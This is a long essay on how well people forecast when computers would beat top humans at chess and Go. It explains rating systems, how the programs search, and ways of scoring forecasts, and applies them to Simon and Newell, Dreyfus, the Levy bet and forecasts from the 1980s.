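# How Well People Forecast the Milestones and Limits of Computer Chess and Go

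## What was predicted, what happened, and how can a prediction be scored?

Computer chess and computer Go are fields of artificial intelligence research in which programs play the two board games, often against people. Both games have two players and involve no chance or hidden information. In chess, each side moves sixteen pieces on an 8×8 board and tries to trap the enemy king. In Go, the players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19×19 grid, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. From the 1950s onwards, programmers, champions, scientists and journalists publicly predicted when a machine would beat the best human at one game or the other, and a few said that no machine ever would. IBM's Deep Blue settled the question for chess by beating Garry Kasparov in May 1997, and AlphaGo, from the Google company DeepMind, settled it for Go by beating Lee Sedol in March 2016.

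Few other questions about AI have both a long record of dated forecasts and a known answer. To compare the forecasts with the answer, we first need to know how players measure strength.

### Ratings and ranks

Chess players measure it in Elo points. Arpad Elo devised the system, and FIDE, the world chess federation, has used it since 1970, according to Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, who tested it on some two million games. A single rating means nothing on its own; only the gap between two ratings does. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, the expected score of A is

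E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take a player 200 points above his opponent. The exponent is −½, 10^(−½) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 comes to 0.76, so the stronger player should collect about 76 points from 100 games. A gap of 400 points gives 10/11, or 91%. As the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) explains, the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of player, and Elo chose his divisor so that one class would mean a score of roughly 75%.

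An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it differs from the chance of winning. A score of 76 points from 100 games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Draws become more common as players get stronger. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) analyzed 7.7 million tournament games and found that the draw rate rose from 22% when the two players' average rating was 1800 to 40% when it was 2400. Among programs rated above 2900, Berg found that equal opponents drew between 46% and 84% of their games, with stronger programs drawing more often.

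After each event the federation changes a player's rating by a constant K times the difference between the actual and the expected score. FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers and at 10 for established players above 2400. A rating is therefore a running estimate that depends on the pool of opponents in which the player earned it, and pools differ. In a message to the AIList Digest (1988), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who led the building of the chess machine Deep Thought, put American ratings 70 to 100 points above FIDE ratings for the same strength. The scale can also change. In March 2024 FIDE compressed its lower ratings, which raised a player at 1500 to 1700. A forecast that extends a trend in ratings therefore extends the effects of the rating system along with changes in playing strength.

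Go players are ranked in kyu and dan. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, puts beginners at 30 kyu. Kyu numbers fall to 1 as players improve. The amateur dan ranks come next and rise from 1 to about 7, and the professional dan ranks above them run from 1 to 9. When players are unequal, the weaker one puts handicap stones on the board before the other's first move, so differences in strength can be measured in stones. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* uses a simple conversion: an amateur grade is worth one stone, a professional grade is worth a third of a stone, a 9-dan professional equals a notional 9-dan amateur, and a handicap of n stones is worth n − ½. By this conversion, a program that beats a 9-dan professional after receiving four handicap stones has played at 9 − 3½, or about 5½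 amateur dan.

The conversion from handicap stones to grades is rough. In 2008 the program MoGo beat Myungwan Kim, an 8-dan professional, with nine stones, which converts to about 1 kyu. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* records that Kim himself put MoGo at 2 to 3 amateur dan. An opponent's familiarity with the program distorts the conversion far more. *Human-Computer Go Challenges*, a match list on computer-go.info, shows that in 1995 two of three young players of about 6-dan strength lost to the program HandTalk while giving it 13 stones, which makes it a 7- or 8-kyu player. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur of only 5 kyu who had spent many games looking for HandTalk's weaknesses, gave it 17 stones and won, which puts it below 21 kyu. Gailly played the shop version, which was perhaps weaker, but that can hardly explain a fourteen-grade difference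 between the two results.

### How the programs choose a move

A brute-force chess program generates every legal move from the current position, every reply to each of them, and so on down to a set number of plies, a ply being one move by one side. At the end of each line, an evaluation function scores the position using the count of pieces, the safety of the kings and similar features. The program then works backwards, taking the highest score wherever it is to move and the lowest wherever the opponent is, and plays the move with the best guaranteed outcome. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so each extra ply multiplies the work by about 35. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines that a sensible opponent would never allow, and at best it cuts the multiplier to its square root, about six. IBM's paper *Deep Blue* gives speeds of 1,100 positions a second for an MIT program of 1962 and 200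 million for the Deep Blue machine. Even with the best possible pruning, that 180,000-fold increase adds only six or seven plies.

This approach worked badly in Go. The board offers a couple of hundred legal moves for much of the game, and nobody managed to write a quick evaluation function that could reliably tell a safe group of stones from a doomed one. Monte Carlo tree search, which spread after Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a paper on it in 2006, replaces the evaluation function with sampling. The program follows a path through the tree of positions it has already examined, adds a new position at the end, plays the game out from there with fast and largely random moves, and records the result for every move along the path. It repeats this thousands of times. It chooses each move within the tree by its average result plus a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. In the usual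 version, the bonus is proportional to √(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the position and n the number of visits to the move. Good moves end up with most of the samples. The method also made faster hardware useful again. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006 because the older algorithms could not use the extra speed to play better.

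Neural-network evaluation replaces hand-written rules with learned judgement. A network takes the board as input and passes it through many layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights until the output fits the examples. AlphaGo combined two kinds of network with Monte Carlo tree search. Its policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few plausible ones. Its value network estimates who will win from a given position. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules alone and learned through self-play (games against itself). The British Go Association notes that AlphaGo Zero took 40 days to become better than the original AlphaGo.

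### The results

Mac Hack VI, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT, entered the Massachusetts Amateur Championship in January 1967 and scored half a point from five games. A report from the time, reprinted in Chess for All Ages (2017), gives it a provisional rating of 1239 and describes it as a beginner. According to ChessBase, by the end of the year it had beaten a player rated about 1500 and won a prize for the lowest class in a local tournament. Greenblatt later recalled that it had an official rating of 1523.

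After that, it is harder to say which program reached a milestone first, and the answer depends more on how the milestone is worded. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory names Bell Laboratories' Belle as the first machine of master strength, with an American rating of 2250. Harry Nelson, a Livermore programmer, worked on the rival program Cray Blitz. In TalkChess' *Question about Program called Belle*, one of Cray Blitz's programmers adds that Belle received its master certificate at the 1983 world computer championship. By this account, Cray Blitz was also rated 2250 at the time but was about five rated games short of the 24 required for the title.

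Two machines have been credited with the first computer victory over a grandmaster, both in 1988. In *Hitech Defeats Denker in AGS Challenge Match*, Berliner credits his own machine, Hitech, which beat Arnold Denker in September, though he concedes that Denker was past the peak at which he had earned the title. Two months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, and Hsu announced that Larsen was the first grandmaster to lose to a computer in a regular tournament. IBM, which hired Hsu the following year, credits Deep Thought with the first grandmaster defeat and omits Hitech. Each claim comes from a party that benefits from it. The win over Larsen is better evidence of a machine's strength because his FIDE rating was 2560 and Denker's rating was about 150 points lower, though Berliner may have used a different scale.

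The later chess results are beyond dispute. In one of them, FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) reports that a program running on an ordinary commercial computer beat the reigning champion.

| Date | Game | Program and opponent | Terms | Program's result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 1967 | Chess | Mac Hack VI, amateur field | Five-round tournament | ½ out of 5 | Chess for All Ages |
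| Oct 1983 | Chess | Belle | Rating of 2200 or more over at least 24 games | US master certificate | TalkChess |
| Sept 1988 | Chess | Hitech, Arnold Denker (grandmaster) | Four-game match | Won 3½–½ | Berliner |
| Nov 1988 | Chess | Deep Thought, Bent Larsen (grandmaster) | One game in a tournament | Won | AIList Digest |
| Feb 1996 | Chess | Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov (world champion) | Six-game match | Won game 1, lost 2–4 | IBM |
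| May 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov (world champion) | Six-game match | Won 3½–2½ | IBM |
| Nov–Dec 2006 | Chess | Deep Fritz, Vladimir Kramnik (world champion) | Six-game match | Won 4–2 | FIDE |
| Aug 2008 | Go | MoGo, Myungwan Kim (8-dan professional) | Nine stones | Won | computer-go.info |
| Mar 2012 | Go | Zen, Masaki Takemiya (9-dan professional) | Four stones | Won | computer-go.info |
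| Oct 2015 | Go | AlphaGo, Fan Hui (2-dan professional) | Even | Won 5–0 | computer-go.info |
| Mar 2016 | Go | AlphaGo, Lee Sedol (9-dan professional) | Even | Won 4–1 | computer-go.info |
| May 2017 | Go | AlphaGo, Ke Jie (top-ranked player) | Even | Won 3–0 | computer-go.info |

Most forecasters spoke of a machine beating the champion, or the best player, so their predictions can be scored against May 1997 for chess and March 2016 for Go. The Computer History Museum's *Defeating the World Chess Champion* gives the exact chess date as 11 May. But winning one match is limited evidence that the machine was the stronger player. Deep Blue took 58% of the points, an edge of about 60 Elo points. With two wins, three draws and a loss, the standard error of that score is about 14 percentage points, so two standard errors either way run from 30% to 86%. The lower part of that range would mean a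 machine clearly weaker than Kasparov. Champions and former champions drew three matches against programs in 2002 and 2003.

A stricter milestone is the date when machines became stronger than any human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts this in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list of computer ratings and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. The two ratings come from different pools of players, but Kramnik's defeat by a program that same year also supports that date. Using this milestone makes the chess date more than nine years later.

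In Go it moves the date by fourteen months, to May 2017. Grace argues for 2017 using the odds of winning. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in all three of their games that May. Under the Elo formula, odds multiply along a chain of opponents, so Zero would be at least Ke Jie's equal even if the earlier version had won only 11% of its games against him.

### What people claimed, and who they were

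A milestone forecast gives a date, or at least a bound, for a stated achievement, so it can eventually be marked right or wrong. A plateau claim says that progress has stopped or soon will. Whether that is true can depend on whether the claim covers only existing programs or the whole field. Someone who said in 2005 that faster computers had stopped helping Go programs was right about the programs of the day, but wrong within a year or two about the field. A ceiling claim goes further and says that no amount of effort will get past a certain level. This is true of perfect play as a matter of logic, because chess and Go are finite games and nothing beats a perfect player. For a particular method, or for a rating list in which nearly every game ends in a draw, it is an empirical claim. One counterexample refutes it, while years without one only make it more plausible.

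Forecasters fall into three groups. Practitioners build game-playing programs or do research on them. Expert players know the game from playing it but usually know little about the programming. Everyone else is an outsider, even if they are eminent in another field.

Several of the most interesting forecasters were both strong players and practitioners who worked on programs. Hans Berliner, who built Hitech, had been world correspondence chess champion. Mikhail Botvinnik was world chess champion and then spent years on his own chess program. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team was also a strong chess player. Martin Müller, a computer Go researcher, is a 5-dan amateur who beat a leading program in 1998 after giving it a 29-stone handicap. A workable rule is to classify people by what they were doing when they made the forecast, and to count anyone then working on programs as a practitioner.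 This rule puts many people who also understood the game among the practitioners, so if practitioners turn out to forecast better, their programming experience may not be the reason.

### Turning a miss into a number

The obvious measure is the error in years, the predicted date minus the actual one. The log-ratio error compares waits instead:

log-ratio error = log2(predicted wait / actual wait)

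The expected wait and the true wait both start on the day of the forecast. A score of 0 means the forecast was exact, +1 means the forecaster expected twice the true wait, and −1 means the forecaster expected half of it.

Two Go forecasts show how much the results can differ from one measure to another. In July 1997, soon after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut suggested that a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go. In May 2014, Rémi Coulom, the author of the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that it would take ten years.

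| Forecaster | Predicted wait | Actual wait (to March 2016) | Error in years | Ratio | Log-ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, July 1997 | 100 years | 18.7 years | +81 | 5.4 | +2.4 |
| Coulom, May 2014 | 10 years | 1.8 years | +8 | 5.5 | +2.4 |

Hut, the outsider, was off by eighty years and the practitioner by eight, but both expected a wait between five and six times as long as the true one. The error in years matters more to someone who has to plan for the event. To judge how well a person estimated the pace of progress, the ratio is fairer, because a forecast made shortly before the event is unlikely to be off by many years.

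The log-ratio has the opposite weakness, because it penalizes small errors heavily when the wait is short. A person who said in February 2016 that computers would need one more year to win at Go was wrong by eleven months and scores +3.6, worse than Hut. Scores for short waits also depend more on the choice of milestone. If the two Go forecasts are scored against the Ke Jie match of May 2017, Coulom's score improves from +2.4 to +1.7, while Hut's barely changes, to +2.3. In chess, the stricter milestone can change a forecast from right to wrong. A forecast of "ten years" made in May 1987 would be perfect if scored against Deep Blue's win, but would score about −1, much too early, against Kramnik's defeat.

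A good score on either measure can come from a lucky habit rather than insight. A pundit who always said that machines would win at chess in twenty years would score −1 in 1957, a perfect 0 in 1977 and +2 in 1992, without having learned anything in between. Because a +2 and a −2 cancel out, a group's signed average shows only which way it leaned. The average of the absolute values shows how far off its members were.

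Forecasts rarely fit the formula exactly. "Maybe ten years" has to count as ten, because the hedge has no number in it. For a range, the geometric mean suits the log-ratio best, so "five to twenty years" also becomes ten. "Never" is an infinite wait, and a single one makes the average infinite. It is sensible to count the nevers separately or use the median, where a never ranks as the latest guess. A forecast that only rules out dates before a certain year gives a minimum error. *Gary K.Kasparov*, by the designers of Deep Thought, reports that early in 1988 someone asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied, "No way." Larsen lost to Deep Thought ten months later. Kasparov had ruled out twelve years, so his log-ratio error is at least +3.8.

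### Probabilities, and the quotations that survive

Forecasts that give a probability instead of a date can be graded with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25, and a forecast of "never", or 0%, gets the worst possible score of 1 if the event happens.

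Forecasters get the best expected score on this measure by stating the probability they believe. If someone believes that an event has probability p but states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, only when q equals p.

Calibration is a different standard, under which about 70% of the events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. Checking it takes many forecasts. Even ten at 70% would be too few, because a calibrated forecaster could easily see anything from four to ten of them come true. Chess and Go offer very few stated probabilities, and the outcomes are not independent. If a thousand people had each given a 70% chance that a machine would beat the world chess champion by the end of 2000, the observed frequency would be 100%, but all thousand forecasts would amount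 to a single trial. Forecasts that give only a date could be treated as medians, so that half of the dates should fall before the event, but this has the same problem. Two games with a few intermediate milestones each are not enough for a meaningful calibration curve. A score can still show how far off a forecast was, and which of several forecasts of the same event was better.

The sample is also biased towards memorable forecasts, and no scoring formula can correct that. Kasparov's "No way" is on record because he was famous, he was wrong, and the people who proved him wrong were writing an article. A club player who said in the same month that it would probably happen within a couple of years had nobody to quote him. Suppose that 20 of 100 forecasts are wildly wrong and 80 are roughly right, and that half of the wild misses get into print but only one in twenty of the near-hits do. Ten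 wild misses and four near-hits survive, so a historian who collects all fourteen will conclude that 71% of forecasters were wildly wrong, when the true figure was 20%. These proportions are invented, but the selection is real, and it also preserves the occasional lucky exact forecast, which makes the forecaster look prescient.

Polls, bets and market prices suffer much less from this. A poll fixes its list of respondents before anyone knows the outcome, a bet has terms and a deadline, and a market price stays on record whether or not it makes a good story. They have other faults, such as small numbers, self-selected participants and questions that did not quite match the eventual event. Even so, one poll of thirty people that keeps all thirty answers is better evidence of what a group believed than thirty quotations from thirty books. A quotation can show that an intelligent person held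 a view at a certain date, and often why, but not how common the view was.

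## Why were the first chess forecasts so far out, in both directions?

On 14 November 1957, at an operations research meeting in Pittsburgh, Herbert Simon predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Simon was a social scientist who had begun programming computers to solve problems. He had written the talk with Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation, a California research institute, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They also expected that, within the same ten years, a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired.

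The chess forecast had a condition: "unless the rules bar it from competition". Taken literally, this makes the forecast nearly impossible to refute, because the chess authorities could keep computers out of the championship. Even Deep Blue did not win the official title, as Sullivan (1997) pointed out in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* a few months after the match. The sensible reading is that a computer would be strong enough to take the title from the champion. That took 39½ years, which gives a log-ratio error of log2(10/39.5), or −2.0. The error is −2.3 if measured to Kramnik's defeat in 2006. When the ten years ran out, in November 1967, Mac Hack VI played at club level.

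### What Simon and Newell had to go on

Simon said he based his predictions on recent developments and the speed of research. In chess the developments were slight. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who became the field's best-known critic, reviewed them in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). In 1955 Newell had proposed some mechanisms for a chess program and admitted that they were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program that played legal chess on a six-by-six board and beat a beginner. In 1957 Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. Simon and Newell's own program, written with J. C. Shaw, came a year after the forecast. In October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

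None of these programs had a rating, so nobody could say how far they were from the champion or how fast they were closing the gap. Simon and Newell's one real success was in logic, where their Logic Theorist program had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on the foundations of mathematics. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI predictions to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, cites a history of the period, according to which the first AI researchers expected a few general principles to underlie all intelligent behaviour, including chess. Researchers who believed this could count progress in logic as progress in chess.

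Some contemporaries found ten years reasonable, and Dreyfus mentions a Russian cyberneticist who called the estimate conservative. Others did not, including a man quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* who laughed at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess". He was right, but he was writing with hindsight and put the speech in the wrong year. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had been more cautious. In Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), he suggested that a computer could play a fair game and might sometimes beat the designer of its program, but he gave no date, so his forecast can't be scored.

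Muehlhauser collected several forecasts by the mathematician I. J. Good, which were for machine intelligence in general, not chess. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years. In 1962 he expected machines to be solving the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, to about 1994, give or take ten years. Such a machine would presumably have beaten the chess champion too, so Good's last forecast implied a date only three years before Deep Blue. The closeness was a coincidence, because Deep Blue was a machine for playing chess, and nothing ultraintelligent had appeared by 2004, the end of Good's range.

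Good's way of stating his uncertainty was better than his dates. He allowed for being off by a factor of 1½ either way, which corresponds to a log-ratio error of about 0.6. Simon's forecast was off by a factor of four.

The earliest systematic poll that Muehlhauser found also concerned general intelligence. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The poll does not show what they expected in chess, and it came fifteen years after Simon's talk, when some of the early confidence had probably gone. But it is a reason not to treat Simon's optimism as the view of the whole field.

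### What Dreyfus said about chess

In 1965 Dreyfus reported that one program, Newell, Shaw and Simon's, had lost to a ten-year-old five years earlier. He also mentioned the Los Alamos program's win against a weak player, so he knew that a computer could beat some players. Popular accounts, however, often have him saying that a computer could not beat a child. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, credits him with the claim that no program could defeat a ten-year-old, and an article on CASTAC's anthropology blog describes his view similarly.

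He wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". This claim was about the programs of December 1965, and it was defensible. Even Mac Hack VI did badly in its first tournament, thirteen months later.

Dreyfus went much further in his claims about the future. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and put chess and Go in the fourth, "complex-formal", which he thought digital computers could handle only to a small extent. The rules of such games are exact, but nobody can examine every continuation, so a program has to judge positions in order to prune the tree well. Dreyfus argued that these judgements depend on each other. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, which side has the initiative and whether a forced mate is coming, and defining those things requires knowing which pieces are in danger. A program that ignores these connections plays crudely,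 but Dreyfus thought that trying to include all of them would make the definition circular and leave the program unable to play at all. He thought humans avoid this problem by leaving terms vague until a decision requires more precision.

Dreyfus concluded that significant progress in this area would require a different kind of computer, of which the brain was the only existing example, and that for digital machines "the boundary is near". This ceiling claim has no date or stated level, so it gets no log-ratio score, but it was refuted when a digital computer beat the world champion.

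The weak point in the argument is the assumption that crude judgements must produce crude play. A brute-force program can use a simple definition of danger because it plays out the captures and threats for several moves before it counts the pieces. The search supplies much of the context that Dreyfus wanted in the definition. He came close to noticing this in a footnote, where he remarked that in every comparison, in chess as well as in checkers and logic, programs without clever selective rules had done at least as well as those with them. He correctly took this as evidence against Simon's approach, but did not ask how well brute-force programs could play on a faster machine.

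The psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot was also pessimistic. In 1964 he called programs very poor players and said he did not have much hope for substantial improvement. Eliot Hearst, another chess master, quoted the remark in *Psychology Today* in June 1967 and added that Mac Hack's tournament results gave de Groot no reason to change his mind. Mac Hack had improved a good deal by the end of that year. ChessBase lists a draw against a player rated 1880 among the program's best results.

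### The game against Mac Hack

In 1967 Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. Papert recounts in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that the newsletter SIGART then printed the game with a single comment, Dreyfus's phrase "no chess program can play even amateur chess". By Papert's account, Dreyfus replied indignantly that he had been misquoted, because he had been stating a fact and not making a prediction.

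Dreyfus was right about the wording, but he had written the sentence in a section headed "Signs of Stagnation", as evidence that the field had stopped advancing and that the obstacle was one of principle. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have written it if he had known that a strong program was about to appear. Papert also argued that if Mac Hack did not count as a significant development, then the nearby boundary lay somewhere above ordinary human competence, and Dreyfus had no grounds for calling researchers deluded. If it did count, Papert said, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had failed its first test.

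Journalists had already reported Dreyfus's diagnosis as a flat prediction. In 1966 the New Yorker set out Simon's forecasts and reported that, according to Dreyfus, computers "can't, and won't" fulfil them. The website Afflictor reprints the item in *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game*.

Dreyfus's game against Mac Hack is weak evidence of anything beyond how well he played chess. He described himself as a rank amateur, and the chess coach who annotated the moves in *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) rated him lower still, as a beginner. Papert's better argument was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Deep Blue was between a thousand and a million times as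 fast as the MIT program of 1962.

### The Levy bet

In August 1968 John McCarthy, a founder of AI research who was then at Stanford, lost a friendly game of chess to David Levy, the reigning Scottish champion, at a party in Edinburgh. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), McCarthy then said that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that it would not. Their host, Donald Michie, who ran the university's machine intelligence department, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

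Levy described the rest in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). He was earning £895 a year as a programming assistant at Glasgow University, so the stake was more than half his salary. He had some grounds for confidence, because a few weeks earlier he had easily beaten the program that Alan Kotok wrote in the early 1960s. Levy and McCarthy didn't write the terms down, but they shook hands and agreed that Levy would collect if he was still undefeated at the end of August 1978.

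Papert, who had not previously heard of the bet, also joined with £250, probably in 1969. He said he would rather bet on five years than ten, but Levy refused, saying that would be unfair to Papert. Edward Kozdrowicki, who helped write the chess program COKO, bet another £250 in the early 1970s. Around 1974 Michie doubled his stake to £500, bringing the total to £1,250, and made a side bet that he would have helped develop the winning program.

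Levy saw no point in a formal match before 1977 because, he said in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, no program was good enough. He played the decisive match in Toronto in 1978, at the end of the ten years, against Chess 4.7. David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University had written the program, which ran on a large Control Data computer in Minneapolis. Levy drew the first game after nearly losing it, then won the next two. In the fourth he dropped his usual caution to see how sharp, tactical chess would work, and lost badly. He won the fifth to take the match 3½–1½.

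A score of 70% corresponds to a gap of about 150 Elo points. Levy believed the true gap was at least 200, because he could have avoided the loss. Five games are too few to decide between the two figures. If one lost game had been enough to settle the bet, McCarthy's forecast would have been almost exactly right.

Levy's style of play also helped him. Michie, quoted in The Spectator (1989), said Levy's method was to "do nothing — but do it very well", keeping the position blocked until the program got into trouble too many moves ahead for it to calculate. Michie thought a stronger player with less experience of computers might well have done worse. McCarthy had therefore bet on something harder than a program reaching Levy's rating.

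McCarthy paid, and wrote to Levy that he did not mind losing the bet. He had expected an intelligent program to win, and was sorry that the progress had come from brute force. Michie and Papert also paid, but by Levy's account Kozdrowicki never did.

In 1979 Levy bet Dan McCracken, a well-known author of programming textbooks, $1,000 that no program would beat him in the next five years. When the five years ended, he beat Cray Blitz, the reigning computer world champion, by about 4–0, though Cray Blitz may have forfeited one game after a hardware fault. He then stopped betting because he could see the programs getting stronger. He offered a $1,000 prize to the first team whose program beat him in a match, and the magazine *Omni* added $4,000. At the end of 1989 Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in London, the score he had predicted.

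### Where Levy went wrong

Levy won both bets, but he also made a much bolder forecast. In about 1973, he wrote that he was "tempted to speculate" that no program would become an International Master before the turn of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes this statement along with part of an interview he gave to *Omni* in 1979.

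International Master is the title below grandmaster, and Levy had held it himself since 1969. The chess federation awards it to people, so his forecast is useful only as a claim about playing strength. Levy's own defeat by a computer is a fair test of that claim. He had forecast a wait of at least 27 years and it took about 16, an error of at least +0.7. He also forecast, in effect, that a computer would never beat the world champion, but one did after 24 years.

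By 1979 he had changed his mind and was "absolutely sure" that a computer would eventually be a "terrifyingly good world champion". He told *Omni* that his opinion of the programs had started to shift in Stockholm in 1974, when one of them gave up a piece for a positional advantage just after he had told the audience that he would be very surprised if it did. But his main reason in 1979 was the progress he expected in hardware. He thought it almost inevitable that computers would be 100,000 or even a million times faster within a decade, and that they would wipe out the best players by sheer force.

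Levy's conclusion was right, but his arithmetic was wrong. He said the top programs of 1979 examined up to two million positions per move, or about 11,000 a second at the usual tournament pace of three minutes a move. In 1997, 18 years later, Deep Blue examined 200 million a second, about 18,000 times as many. Computers needed much less extra speed than Levy had assumed, but took longer to reach it.

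| Forecaster | Event | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Log-ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer able to win the world title | 10 years | 39.5 years | −2.0 |
| McCarthy, 1968 | Program beats Levy in a match | 10 years | 21 years | −1.1 |
| Papert, about 1969 | Program beats Levy in a match | 5 years | 20 years | −2.0 |
| Levy, 1968 | Program beats Levy in a match | More than 10 years | 21 years | Bound held |
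| Levy, about 1973 | Program of International Master strength | At least 27 years | 16 years | At least +0.7 |
| Levy, about 1973 | Computer world champion | Never | 24 years | Infinite |
| Levy, 1979 | Program beats Levy in a match | More than 5 years | 11 years | Bound held |

### Short horizons, luck and measured progress

A short horizon does not explain the difference between the good and bad forecasts in the table. Papert's forecast had the shortest horizon of the dated ones, and it missed by the same factor as Simon's. Levy did well over short periods because he was betting that something would not happen yet, and that bet wins every time until the event happens. Winning it is little guide to when the event will come, and Levy was wrong when he extended his prediction to the end of the century.

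Luck played some part in Levy's record, since he came close to losing the first game in Toronto. Unlike most forecasters, he could also work to make his predictions come true, because he was forecasting matches in which he would play himself. He trained hard with another International Master, Danny Kopec, for the match against Cray Blitz.

Knowing how strong the programs were helped forecasters, but it wasn't enough. Levy knew this better than almost anyone in 1973, and Dreyfus described the programs of 1965 fairly but still drew the wrong conclusion about their successors. Both lacked a measured rate of improvement. Simon could not have had one, because no program entered a human tournament until Mac Hack did in 1967.

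By 1978 it was possible to make a rough estimate of when programs would reach a given level. Monroe Newborn, an organizer of computer chess tournaments, later suggested to Levy that Chess 4.7 had been rated about 2000, perhaps more, and Levy agreed. If that is an American rating, like Mac Hack's 1239 or 1523 eleven years earlier, programs had gained about 45 to 65 points a year. At that pace they would reach master level, 2200, between 1981 and 1983, and Levy's own level, which he put at about 2510 on the American scale, between 1986 and 1990. Belle received its master certificate in October 1983, and Deep Thought beat Levy at the end of 1989.

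The fit is closer than we should expect from two data points, one of which is uncertain by nearly 300 rating points. It is also easy to pick the right line once the answer is known. Someone who drew it in 1978 would have had to assume that faster computers would keep producing stronger play, which many experts doubted. But the calculation needed only published ratings and some subtraction, and it would have given more accurate dates than Simon's theory of problem solving or Levy's intuition about the game.

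## Who foresaw Deep Blue's victory, and how closely?

By the early 1980s forecasters had the ratings that Simon had lacked in 1957, but they still disagreed widely. At the North American Computer Chess Championship in autumn 1982, several people predicted when a program would become world champion. Monroe Newborn, who helped organize these tournaments and entered his own program, said five years. Mike Valvo, an International Master, said ten. Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote chess programs for home computers, said 15, and Ken Thompson, one of Belle's two designers, said more than 20. The most common guess was around 2000.

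The actual wait was 14½ years. The Spracklens' log-ratio error was therefore almost exactly 0, and the most common guess had an error of +0.3. Newborn expected about a third of the actual wait, an error of −1.5. Thompson gave only a lower bound, so his error was at least +0.5.

Newborn had seen programs improve in jumps. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2006), he said he thought iterative deepening had taken programs from ordinary tournament strength almost to master level within a year or two. A program using this technique searches one ply, then two, then three, and uses each search to guide the next. Belle's purpose-built hardware then produced another jump. Newborn also remembered that newcomers to the tournaments were usually optimistic until some painful defeats made them realists. He had been organizing tournaments for twelve years by 1982, but his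 forecast was still the most optimistic of the four.

Two years later, experts on a panel at a conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) disagreed about whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

### Levy's straight line

In 1986 David Levy, who had won two bets against the programmers, published a graph in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986) to try to predict when a program would first beat the world champion in a match. He used performance ratings, which estimate a player's strength from the results of a single event. For example, a program that scores 50% against opponents averaging 2200 has a performance rating of 2200. As he later explained to the Computer History Museum, he plotted the programs' performance ratings against people by year and drew the best-fitting straight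 line. He then read the predicted year off the line.

Accounts differ on which year that was. Levy remembered it as 1997 when he spoke to the museum in 2005, and called his prediction "spot on". He gave the same year in 2016, in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*. But in a March 1993 Usenet discussion, Phelps and Whitley's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, the chess enthusiast Jay Whitley summarized the forecast from Levy and Newborn's 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*. According to his summary, the line ran through the results of 1967 to 1985 and reached world champion level in 1994.

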